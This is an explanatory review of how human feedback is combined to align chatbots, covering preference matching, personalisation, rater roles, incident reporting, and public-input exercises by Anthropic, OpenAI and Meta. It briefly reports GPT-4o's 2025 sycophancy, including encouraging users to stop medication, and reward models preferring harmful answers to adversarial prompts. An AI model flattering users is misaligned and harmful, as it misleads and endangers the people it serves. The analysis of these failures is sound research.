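Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, tries to make the model's answers as varied as the raters' opinions. It replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), where r(y) is the score of an answer y and π(y) is its probability. The second term rewards answers the model rarely gives. The average is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r). If A scores 0.405 higher than B, the model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, regardless of what the starting model preferred.

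In its pure form, this produces bad text because it gives some probability to every possible string of words, including nonsense that no rater scored. Xiao and colleagues applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. A measure of the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell by less than half, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B.

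Preference matching also made the answers longer. With a penalty of 0.1, Llama 2's answers averaged 131 tokens (words or pieces of words) after ordinary training and 207 to 256 after preference matching. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose slightly, from 5.5 to as much as 6.2. Raters tend to favour longer answers, so a developer would have to check that the extra length was useful.

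A more basic objection is that matching the split in opinion satisfies fewer people. In the table, giving replies in proportion to raters' preferences satisfies 52% of users, while always giving A satisfies 60%, because a random draw often gives people the reply that the other group wanted. Someone who asks once about their loss can't see that the model might have answered differently another time. The case for variety is stronger when many people use the same model to form their opinions, or when one person asks for several ideas. On a factual question, it would be absurd to give 40% of users the wrong answer because 40% of raters believed it.

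Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. A developer can take a wide range as a sign that raters may have disagreed or used different standards. The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some workers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Without data on which standard each worker used, the method attributed more of the variation in scores to hidden context when the researchers combined the two sets of comparisons than when they kept them apart.

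A developer can choose answers cautiously by comparing the low end of each answer's spread of scores instead of the middle. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the cautious version did so 13% of the time. The cautious version was nearly as accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

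This caution would favour replies that nobody in a divided public strongly dislikes, such as the one that asks the grieving person what would help. That is sometimes the ideal reply. On other subjects, the same caution could produce the bland lists of arguments that tuned models already give. It could also let a small group block an answer that nearly everyone else wanted, if the group hated it enough.

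### Different answers for different people

Even PRISM's most popular model had only a 45% chance of being chosen over three others, so giving everyone the same model leaves many people with their second or third choice. Personalisation avoids the need for a single winner. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two equally common types of user want opposite replies. Any mix of replies that is the same for everyone has an average value of 0.5, while giving each type the reply it wants has a value of 1.

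A user can be religious, over 65 and Brazilian, and each of those groups may prefer a different reply. With 20 such traits there are over a million combinations, so a developer can't train a separate model for each. Brodkey and colleagues' method instead learns a mix of answers for each group, then combines the mixes for the user's groups. It needs only one comparison per person. For every group on the developer's list, its distortion approaches the level that Gölz and colleagues proved to be the best possible for a whole population.

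They tested the new method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28, so that group got roughly 78% of what the best fixed mix of coffees would have given it. Under the new method, the distortion averaged 1.08, or about 93%. The new method also did better in a second test, which used ratings that a language model had made up for six answers to one question. Neither test involved training a language model on many prompts, which is much harder than learning people's preferences among four coffees.

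The error for a group depends on how many of its members have given comparisons. A fair sample therefore needs ten times as many comparisons in total to reach the same error for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%. This is another reason to recruit extra members of small groups, as Pew does.

The guarantee's usefulness also depends on which groups are on the list. It compares what a group gets with the best single mix for that group, which may be poor if the members disagree with one another. If nearly all of them share a favourite reply, the method comes close to giving it to them. Grouping people by age or gender would probably help little, since Ali and colleagues found that members of the same demographic group often disagree about the same answer. Brodkey and colleagues proved that personalisation can't improve the worst case at all if what the developer knows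 about its users has no connection with what they want. For the grieving person, knowing that they are religious would help far more, but many users won't want a chatbot to record their religion.

Chatbots already have much of this information through users' settings, custom instructions and memory of past conversations. If users split 60/40, guessing each person's group from it beats always giving the majority's reply only if the guesses are right more than 60% of the time. If they split 99/1, the guesses have to be right more than 99% of the time. A wrong guess may also be worse than an impersonal reply, for example when a chatbot assumes that a grieving atheist wants a prayer. People who switch memory off would still get a default answer, which the developer would have to choose by one of the other rules.

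A chatbot that adapts to each user's approval will flatter those who enjoy flattery, a weakness OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o. Giving users what they prefer also doesn't help people who are affected by a reply but never asked for it, such as tenants who receive letters a chatbot wrote for their landlord.

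## Whose judgement should count, and for which decisions?

A developer that protects the worst-off group, or gives each user a different answer, still has to decide whose judgement defines a good answer. It could rely on a sample of the public, experts, the people an answer affects most, volunteers who report problems, or itself. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree partly because they have different ideas about what raters are for.

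### Three jobs a rater can do

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have. In the first, which he calls extension, raters judge each case as the developer's own staff would if they had the time, and staff can overrule a rater they disagree with. In the second, raters supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. The developer has reason to take this evidence seriously even when it disagrees with the raters, because they may know something it doesn't. In the third, raters have the authority to settle a question. Their verdict counts because they are a fair sample of the public, and the developer has reason to follow it even if it thinks they are mistaken, much as people accept a vote that they lost.

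| Job | Whom to recruit | A typical question | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer fits company policy? | Compare with the developer's own answers | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Is this true, given what you know? | See whether raters agree | Majority verdict |
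| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | Record how opinion splits |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | Not by agreement | Whatever rule is fair, often majority vote |

A check on raters' answers that suits one task can ruin the data for another. If raters disagree about the right dose of a drug, some of them are wrong, and it is useful to find out which. But when a developer asks whether a joke is offensive, the aim is to measure the disagreement, and dropping the outliers removes it.

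Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent", because authority depends on the raters' independence from the developer. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people at random to judge the reply to the grieving person, and 600 want the faith-based version while 400 want the secular one. The developer's staff prefer the secular version and drop raters who often disagree with them. If this removes 60% of the raters who want the faith-based reply and 20% of the others, 240 and 320 remain, so support for the faith-based reply falls from 60% to 43%. Training raters on the staff's worked examples, or overruling them afterwards, has a similar effect.

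It was reasonable for OpenAI to screen InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its researchers, because it said that it was aligning the model partly to those researchers' preferences. Presenting the result as the public's judgement would have been misleading. Coyne calls this misattribution, and he thinks it matters because responsibility for harmful answers then seems to pass to the raters while the developer keeps control.

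The other mixtures cause less trouble. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because jurors are fairly good at finding the truth and because they were chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, but not if the staff themselves want to follow an outside standard, such as what a community considers harmful. The staff should then recruit people who know that standard.

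Many instructions don't specify whose standards raters should apply. OpenAI asked its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a contractor could have judged this by company policy, their own view or their community's. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

### The public, experts and the people affected

The case for a representative public starts from questions that no expert can settle, such as how a chatbot should handle a political controversy. Neither firms nor their workers have much claim to decide these questions, since the firm hired its staff, and contractors applied for the work and passed a test. A random draw gives every member of the public the same chance of deciding, and nobody on the panel owes their place to the company. Coyne draws on philosophers who would choose legislators by lot, though he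 finds random selection more plausible for a group than for one person. People on the losing side of a panel's decision have some reason to accept it, because they may be in the majority on other questions.

A panel has this standing only if the developer agrees beforehand to be bound by its decision, and Coyne notes that developers seldom say so explicitly. Enough of the people invited must also take part. If only 3% do, most of the public had a chance to decide only in a formal sense. And a rater who compares two answers in a minute has considered the question far less than a member of a citizens' assembly, who hears evidence first.

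Experts' judgement should count for more where an answer can be right or wrong. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows why asking more people can't make up for a lack of knowledge. Suppose 101 people judge independently whether a dose is safe. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger sample does even worse. A perfectly representative sample would have the same misconception as the population it was drawn from.

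Expertise in a subject doesn't extend to every decision about it. A pharmacist knows whether a dose is correct, but whether a chatbot should give doses to someone who hasn't seen a doctor depends on how to weigh the danger of a mistake against the harm of leaving people without help. Pharmacists have no special right to decide that for everyone.

The people most affected by a harm are often the first to notice it. This is the central idea of standpoint epistemology, the philosophical view that people's social position affects what they can know. Coyne uses it to argue that a developer looking for harms needs a wide range of raters more than it needs each group in the right proportion. Suppose a harm falls on a group that makes up 1% of the population, and one member in 20 would notice it in the answers they rate. A representative sample of 300 people has about three members of the group,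 and the chance that at least one of them notices the harm is 14%. If the developer recruits 100 members, the chance is over 99%. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes a related case for involving affected people in evaluation, because the social setting in which people use an AI system shapes what it does.

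Being affected by a decision doesn't give a group the right to make it alone. Landlords and tenants are both affected by a chatbot that writes letters about rent, and they would probably rate the same letter differently. Oversampling is easiest to defend when the developer wants to discover problems, because one credible report is enough to start an investigation. To estimate what share of people object, the developer has to correct for the oversampling by weighting, as Pew does.

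### The developer's own rules

Coyne gives two arguments for leaving some judgements with the developer. The first is that this keeps the developer accountable. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, a developer that deferred to a thousand raters can blame them, but they are anonymous people who each made a few dozen choices, and nobody can sue them or vote them out. A developer that writes its own rules and hires people to apply them can't shift the blame in this way. The second argument is that the product belongs to the company, which has an interest in its reputation, and perhaps in its freedom of speech, when its chatbot talks to customers.

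When designers make these decisions, a few people decide for hundreds of millions of users, which Coyne says risks elitism and paternalism. The accountability argument is also weaker than it looks. A government that sets up an independent agency is still accountable for the agency's design, and a developer could be accountable for a badly chosen panel in the same way. But the argument counts against arrangements in which the developer, the vendor and the raters can blame each other.

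### What volunteers find

Self-selection distorts estimates of what people think, but it is much less of a problem for finding out what has gone wrong. Dai's essay of August 2026 describes three groups that researchers treat as "the public": a product's users, people recruited for studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report something. Records of real conversations show how people use a chatbot, but not why, or what happened afterwards. Researchers can use studies to find out why, but studies put people in an artificial setting and cover only what the researchers thought to ask. People who report a problem choose the subject themselves.

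Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system in which people who use a particular AI product, or are affected by its use, report their experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts if they show certain patterns. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency.

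A random sample can miss rare harms. If a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000, it harms 50,000 people. A random sample of 2,000 users has only an 18% chance of including even one of them. But if 1% of those harmed report it, the administrator has 500 reports to read.

Users did something similar after an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users. They posted examples online, including cases in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts on Twitter crudely added up these reports, which helped show OpenAI that many people had the same complaint. But this only works for problems that make popular posts, so reports of a fault that harms a few people in a dull way won't spread.

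The reporting systems that change something are the ones that add up their reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in its database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from them. Officials monitor the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports about YouTube through a browser extension in 2020 and 2021. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for the videos people regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst.

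Reporting also has a democratic justification. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues point out that most proposals for "democratic AI" ask for public input before a model's release, like an election. They argue that a government needs continuing consent while in power, and that the public likewise needs a way to object to an AI system already in use.

### Reports without known reporting rates

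A report counts only the people who send one, so an administrator can't tell whether a group reports more because it suffers more or because it complains more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, handle this by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. By Bayes' rule,

share of reports / share of population = (group's harm rate / average harm rate) × (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

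Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but sends 17.5% of the reports of unfair refusal, so it reports at 1.75 times the average rate. That ratio is the group's harm rate relative to the average, multiplied by its number of reports per harm relative to the average. The administrator can't measure the second factor, but may be willing to assume a limit on it, for example that no group sends more than 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average. The group's harm rate must then be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. If the limit were 1.75 or higher, the reports would not show that the group's harm rate was above average. The limit is an assumption, but people can at least debate whether it is reasonable.

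Reports also arrive over time, and someone who checks the figures after each one will eventually see a cluster that arose by chance. Dai and colleagues require stronger evidence before flagging a group, to allow for repeated checking and for the number of groups. In their tests, the probability of ever wrongly flagging any group was at most 10%, and this limit held exactly or approximately depending on the version of the test.

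The researchers replayed the reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. The test raised an alarm if a group's share of reports was more than twice its estimated share of the people vaccinated. Depending on the version, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been between late February and late March 2021. Later research confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But this was easier than discovering the side effect, because doctors had already described individual cases and the researchers knew to look for myocarditis.

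The second test used real US mortgage decisions from 2019 and simulated reports from rejected applicants. The first group flagged typically had about 1.5 to 2 times the average rate of refusals despite healthy finances. The simulation also showed how easily the assumed ceiling can be exceeded. When applicants with worse finances were more likely to report, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per unfair refusal as the average. The test then flagged groups sooner, but the groups it flagged had suffered less.

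Comparing groups gives little evidence about whether harm is rising overall. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that growing counts in databases built from news stories may reflect more press interest or wider use of AI, so researchers need to adjust them for exposure. Organised groups can also flood a reporting system, as they do with online reviews. However, investigators can check a report of a wrong dose but not whether someone sincerely prefers one answer.

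Systems for reporting AI flaws are still at an early stage. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, compared 12 of them and found that people struggle to learn where to send a report, and have to send it again to every company whose system has the same flaw. Their tool, FLARE-AI, requires answers to only six questions and prepares one report for many recipients. When it was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Delivery also doesn't guarantee a response. For example, YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of Mozilla's findings.

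### Are preferences the right goal?

Someone could accept all of this and still object to training on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, which don't always fit on one scale. A single score works for planning a trip, where most people can trade time against comfort. It works badly for someone choosing between taking a job abroad and caring for a sick parent, who may think neither is better. Preferences also change, sometimes in response to addiction or oppression, and a system that pursues people's current preferences may alter them. A majority's preferences can also be unjust to everyone else.

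Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its role, and that the system should be trained to meet them. For example, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which hard choice is right for someone, and may refuse to help them hurt others. Such standards would give a reason to reject flattery even if every user enjoyed it.

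The paper also defends ordinary practice. Raters in RLHF mostly answer narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows the user's instructions, rather than saying what they personally want, so their choices are evidence about a standard that somebody has already set. On this view, developers can keep collecting comparisons but should stop describing them as the goal. Applying a standard takes skill, so this weakens the case for a representative sample of raters, but it strengthens the case for having a representative group write the standard. Defenders of preferences can respond that a standard needs a justification too. If a user wants a warm reply and the rules require a formal one, whoever wrote the rules owes that user a reason.

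### Participation without power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, worry that asking people for their views can disguise how little influence they have. They call this "participation-washing". People who label data or solve picture puzzles on websites already take part in building AI, often unpaid and without knowing it. Companies sometimes consult people in one-off workshops and are free to ignore the conclusions. Sloane and colleagues contrast both with long-term partnerships in which communities share in the decisions, though they doubt that companies can do this well. They recommend asking people for consent, offering to pay them, and designing each consultation to suit its setting.

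Later work develops the point about power. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares these distinctions to Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which ranks ways of involving citizens by how much power they gain. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies the brokers who run such projects and must manage the inequality between developers and participants. *Experimental Publics*, on public tests that try to provoke AI systems into bad behaviour, distinguishes feedback used to improve a system from feedback that is part of public deliberation.

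People can supply good evidence without having any power. If a developer finds in a survey that 30% of patients misread its chatbot's advice, it has learned something useful, even if the patients have no vote on the product. The survey becomes participation-washing when the company presents it as the public's decision, which is the misattribution that Coyne describes. Long partnerships also have a representation problem, because a developer can sustain them with only a few communities, and those may be the best organised. Sloane and colleagues accept that partnerships don't scale easily. A more practical test of good faith is whether the developer stated beforehand which results would make it change the model.

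### Four tasks, sorted

Coyne recommends collecting separate feedback on different qualities instead of asking which answer is better overall. The table lists four tasks he discusses and adds the raters each position would choose.

| Task | Representative public | Experts | People most affected | Developer's rules | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should replies sound excited or neutral? | A sample of users | Editors | Users in distress | Raters with a style guide | Users who dislike the tone |
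| Should the chatbot state who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random sample of US adults | Election officials | Voters and poll workers | Raters with a written election policy | People who report false or evasive answers |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | A random sample, recording the split | Scholars of language | People the words insult, oversampled | Raters with a list of banned words | People who felt insulted |
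| Is the dose correct? | A random sample | Doctors and pharmacists | Patients who take the drug | Raters with an approved drug reference | Patients and nurses who report errors |

Coyne favours the developer's judgement on tone, because there is no correct answer and the product belongs to the company. Surveys would still help the company avoid annoying its users. The GPT-4o episode suggests an exception for people in distress, because an excited tone can harm them.

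For the election question, he favours a panel with authority, because refusing to answer affects public debate even though the winner is a matter of fact. This seems right only if the panel's power is limited. It could decide whether the chatbot answers such questions, but a vote can't change who won, so people who know the official results should supply any answer.

Judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about people's opinions, and a simple majority vote would hide disagreement. Suppose a phrase insults a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 70% of its members object, compared with 10% of everyone else. Only 16% of the public objects, so a majority vote would label the phrase harmless. Recording how many people object preserves the 16%, and oversampling the group makes the estimate of 70% much more precise.

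Doctors and pharmacists should judge whether the dose in an answer is right, but they can't check every answer, and volunteers can help them decide where to look. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital that collects clinicians' complaints about software that writes up medical appointments. The complaints might show that the software tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its staff and tell the supplier, even without knowing what share of the notes contain the error.

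Once the tasks are sorted, the developer has several sets of ratings that can conflict, such as when a warmer reply makes a warning about a dose less clear. Coyne acknowledges that someone has to decide how much each set counts, and that the developer's staff, people with relevant knowledge, or a panel of the public could make this decision.

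## What have developers done with feedback from samples of the public?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked a thousand or more members of the public how AI systems should behave. Each kept the right to decide what to do with the answers, so none met Coyne's condition for giving a panel real authority, which is to promise beforehand to follow its decision. The exercises differ in how much they left to the participants. Besides choosing who takes part, somebody has to write the questions, supply the possible answers, combine people's choices, and accept or reject the result.

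### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic's staff chose the principles for its chatbot, Claude. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that experiments with public input into technology, let members of the public write the principles instead. They recruited about 1,000 US adults, roughly matched to the population on age, gender, income and region.

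The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied a few example statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast over 38,000 votes, so a typical person voted on only a few dozen statements.

Polis also sorts people into groups that vote alike, and it found two. To choose statements that both groups supported, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

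p = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

Adding the 1 and 2 pulls the estimate toward 50% when only a few people have voted. The statement's score is the product of the two groups' estimates.

Suppose one group has 800 voters and the other has 200. If 95% of the large group and 40% of the small one agree with a statement, 84% of all voters support it, but it scores 0.38. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores 0.64 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it overall. This rule gives the small group almost a veto, whereas the large group would dominate in ordinary RLHF.

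A drawback of the veto is that it discards whatever the groups disagree about. For example, the final list has no statements on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. The public's constitution contains no guidance on such questions, so the model relies on what it learned elsewhere in training.

Anthropic's researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions that begin "Choose the response that". The finished list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own list. It put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

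The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing.

The two models' political opinions, measured with OpinionQA, were similar. The selection rule probably helps explain this, since statements that both groups accept contain little that could move a model toward either one. None of the tests measured whether the participants preferred the model trained on their own principles.

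Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude instead of replacing it with the public's. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. Few people would object to that principle, and adopting it probably required little of the company, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a principle it disliked.

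### Ranking the risks of AI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had run a simpler exercise with OpenAI a few months earlier, described in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans chose between pairs of possible endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public", and could add endings of their own. Software scored each ending by its wins and losses. The sample matched the census on age, gender, income and region.

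Participants wrote 44 of the 136 endings, including all of the top five, and CIP wrote the other 92. If authorship made no difference, participants would take all five top places about 0.3% of the time. Participants added their endings along the way, so those endings probably had fewer votes, and scores based on fewer votes vary more. Even so, a list written only by the organisers would have left out what people ranked highest. The top-ranked ending expressed a wish that people should fully understand AI systems, and a worry about relying too much on something they don't understand.

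CIP designed the exercise to find out which risks developers should build tests for, but participants ranked oversight, understanding and governance above every specific risk. Some of the recommendations therefore concerned company policy, such as publishing data on how people use chatbots.

CIP removed participants' statements that it could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. Nobody could vote on that view, so the results can't show how many Americans would have supported it. The rule was sensible for a project intended to produce practical advice, but it meant the project could only recommend ways of going ahead with AI.

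OpenAI took part as what CIP called a "committed audience", which meant attending a discussion and responding to the report. The six participants in the discussion had all volunteered for it, so the people who spoke to the company directly were self-selected. In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, listed projects it was already running, and promised to advance research in line with the recommendations. It did not name a test it would build or give a date.

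### Meta's community forums

Meta has used a slower method that gives participants time to hear arguments. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to gather 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a forum on AI chatbots. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans and chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it.

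The second survey records what people think after considering a question, unlike a quick vote or a click. But the organisers choose the briefing material and the proposals, so the survey doesn't collect considered opinions on proposals left off the list. Meta treated the results as advice and had not agreed to change a product if a majority objected to it.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

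OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Before the February 2025 edition, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though some early findings led to changes in the document.

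OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger project that followed in August 2025. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, which has around 4% of the world's population. The sample was diverse in Coyne's sense, but it did not represent the world or ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI acknowledges that its selection criteria introduced bias.

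Participants didn't read the Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and showed four answers to each. It generated three to cover different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. This should give raters a wider choice than four independent answers from one model, which tend to express the same values. Each person ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and gave reasons. They also scored criteria OpenAI had written and could add their own, so they had some way to ask for things none of the answers offered.

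To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI instructed a model, the "Model Spec Ranker", to rank the same answers according to the document. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If this means putting a pair of answers in the same order, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, and 80% is about five of the six pairs among four answers. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

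The 80% figure depends heavily on the prompts OpenAI chose. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people agree with the ranker 85% of the time on most subjects and 60% of the time on the disputed ones. If disputed subjects make up a fifth of the prompts, the average is 80%, and if they make up half, it is 72.5%. Neither figure would measure how often the Spec disagrees with the public in real conversations, unless the prompts matched the mix of things people ask.

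The ranker also had to interpret vague rules. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced its interpretation of the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect preferences the ranker learned from other raters rather than the Spec's content.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. But reading every response becomes impractical as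 the number of participants grows.

OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether the participants would have agreed that the proposals reflected their views. A person who ranks a blunt answer above an evasive one may dislike only that evasion, but the rule written from their choice may cover thousands of other cases. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and acknowledges that so much automation may weaken the legitimacy it hoped to gain. It released the participants' responses as a public dataset, so other researchers can try to derive different rules from them.

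### What reached the Model Spec

One of the changes OpenAI adopted concerned political content. The earlier text allowed "general" persuasive content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study. The change appears in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. That edition includes an example in which the model writes a speech for a candidate on request.

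The revision is closer to a clarification than a new policy, since the old rule already permitted general persuasion. OpenAI sorted its proposals into clarifications and changes of principle, and said in advance that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority. Users can override some rules in the Spec, such as those on tone, but not "root" or "system" rules. In the October 2025 edition, the rule against targeted political manipulation is a root rule and the one against erotica is a system rule. Participants therefore disagreed most with some of the rules that OpenAI was least willing to change.

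OpenAI declined two requests with substantial support. OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both report that many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, and many wanted erotica for consenting adults. The October 2025 Model Spec still rules out the first and allows the second only in special contexts, such as scientific, historical or artistic ones.

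OpenAI has a good reason for refusing tailored political content. The harm comes from many messages combined, so a participant who judges one persuasive letter to one voter sees very little of it. If each letter changes the mind of one reader in a hundred, a campaign that sends ten million letters changes 100,000 minds. OpenAI makes this argument itself, pointing out that the study recorded individual preferences on specific prompts and did not ask people to weigh broader social effects.

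OpenAI chose not to tell participants in its study about the danger of mass targeting, then gave that danger as a reason not to allow the tailored content most of them wanted. In a forum like Meta's, it could have presented the argument and asked people again. If most of them still wanted tailored content, OpenAI would have had to defend its refusal to an informed public. If they changed their minds, its rule would have gained some of the legitimacy OpenAI wanted from the project.

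OpenAI said that it agreed in principle with the request for erotica, but it has delayed acting on it. The Spec mentions that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since May 2024, so the self-selected feedback agreed with the recruited sample. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an adult mode in October 2025, and the company first planned to release it that December, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that OpenAI later put it on indefinite hold to concentrate on products for businesses, and that some executives and investors had been uneasy about it. It still had no launch date in September 2026 (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

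Changing the Spec doesn't immediately change the models either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, partly because training lags behind new editions. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers follow their makers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 came out before the August study, so the result doesn't measure how well models follow the new wording, but it does show that a model may not reliably follow a rule that is in the Spec.

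OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two editions and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice. The new edition also drops many of the detailed rules on style, which are among the easiest for users to override. A future sample of the public would therefore have fewer written rules to revise in the area where OpenAI has been most open to changing them.

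### Who made the decisions

| | Collective Constitutional AI | 2023 risk exercise | Meta's 2023 forum | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the population? | Anthropic and CIP (US adults) | CIP (US adults) | Meta and Stanford (four countries) | OpenAI (English readers in 19 countries) |
| Who chose the questions? | Anthropic and CIP | CIP | Meta and Stanford | OpenAI |
| Who supplied the answers? | Mostly participants, with moderation | CIP wrote 92, participants 44 | Meta and Stanford | OpenAI, though participants could add criteria |
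| Who chose the aggregation rule? | Anthropic and CIP (agreement across groups) | CIP (wins and losses) | Meta and Stanford (surveys before and after discussion) | OpenAI (new rules drafted by models and a researcher) |
| Who could refuse the result? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | OpenAI |

Participants had the most control in Collective Constitutional AI, where they wrote most of the statements and their votes decided which ones were kept. Yet only one principle is known to have been added to the constitution Anthropic used for its products. OpenAI's participants chose among answers that the company had supplied, and some of their preferences led to changes in the published rules. Giving participants more control therefore doesn't necessarily give them more influence on the product. It may even give them less, because a company that has written the questions and answers is less likely to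 get a result it can't use.

Better sampling would not have altered much of this. If OpenAI had invited people at random in every country and language, and nearly all of them had accepted, it would have known far more accurately how many people want tailored political content, but it could still have refused. In its March 2026 account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI explains that a broad set of its own staff approve each update and that public feedback is one of several inputs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), by October 2026 OpenAI was saying that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. The public as a group has no decision of its own in this arrangement.

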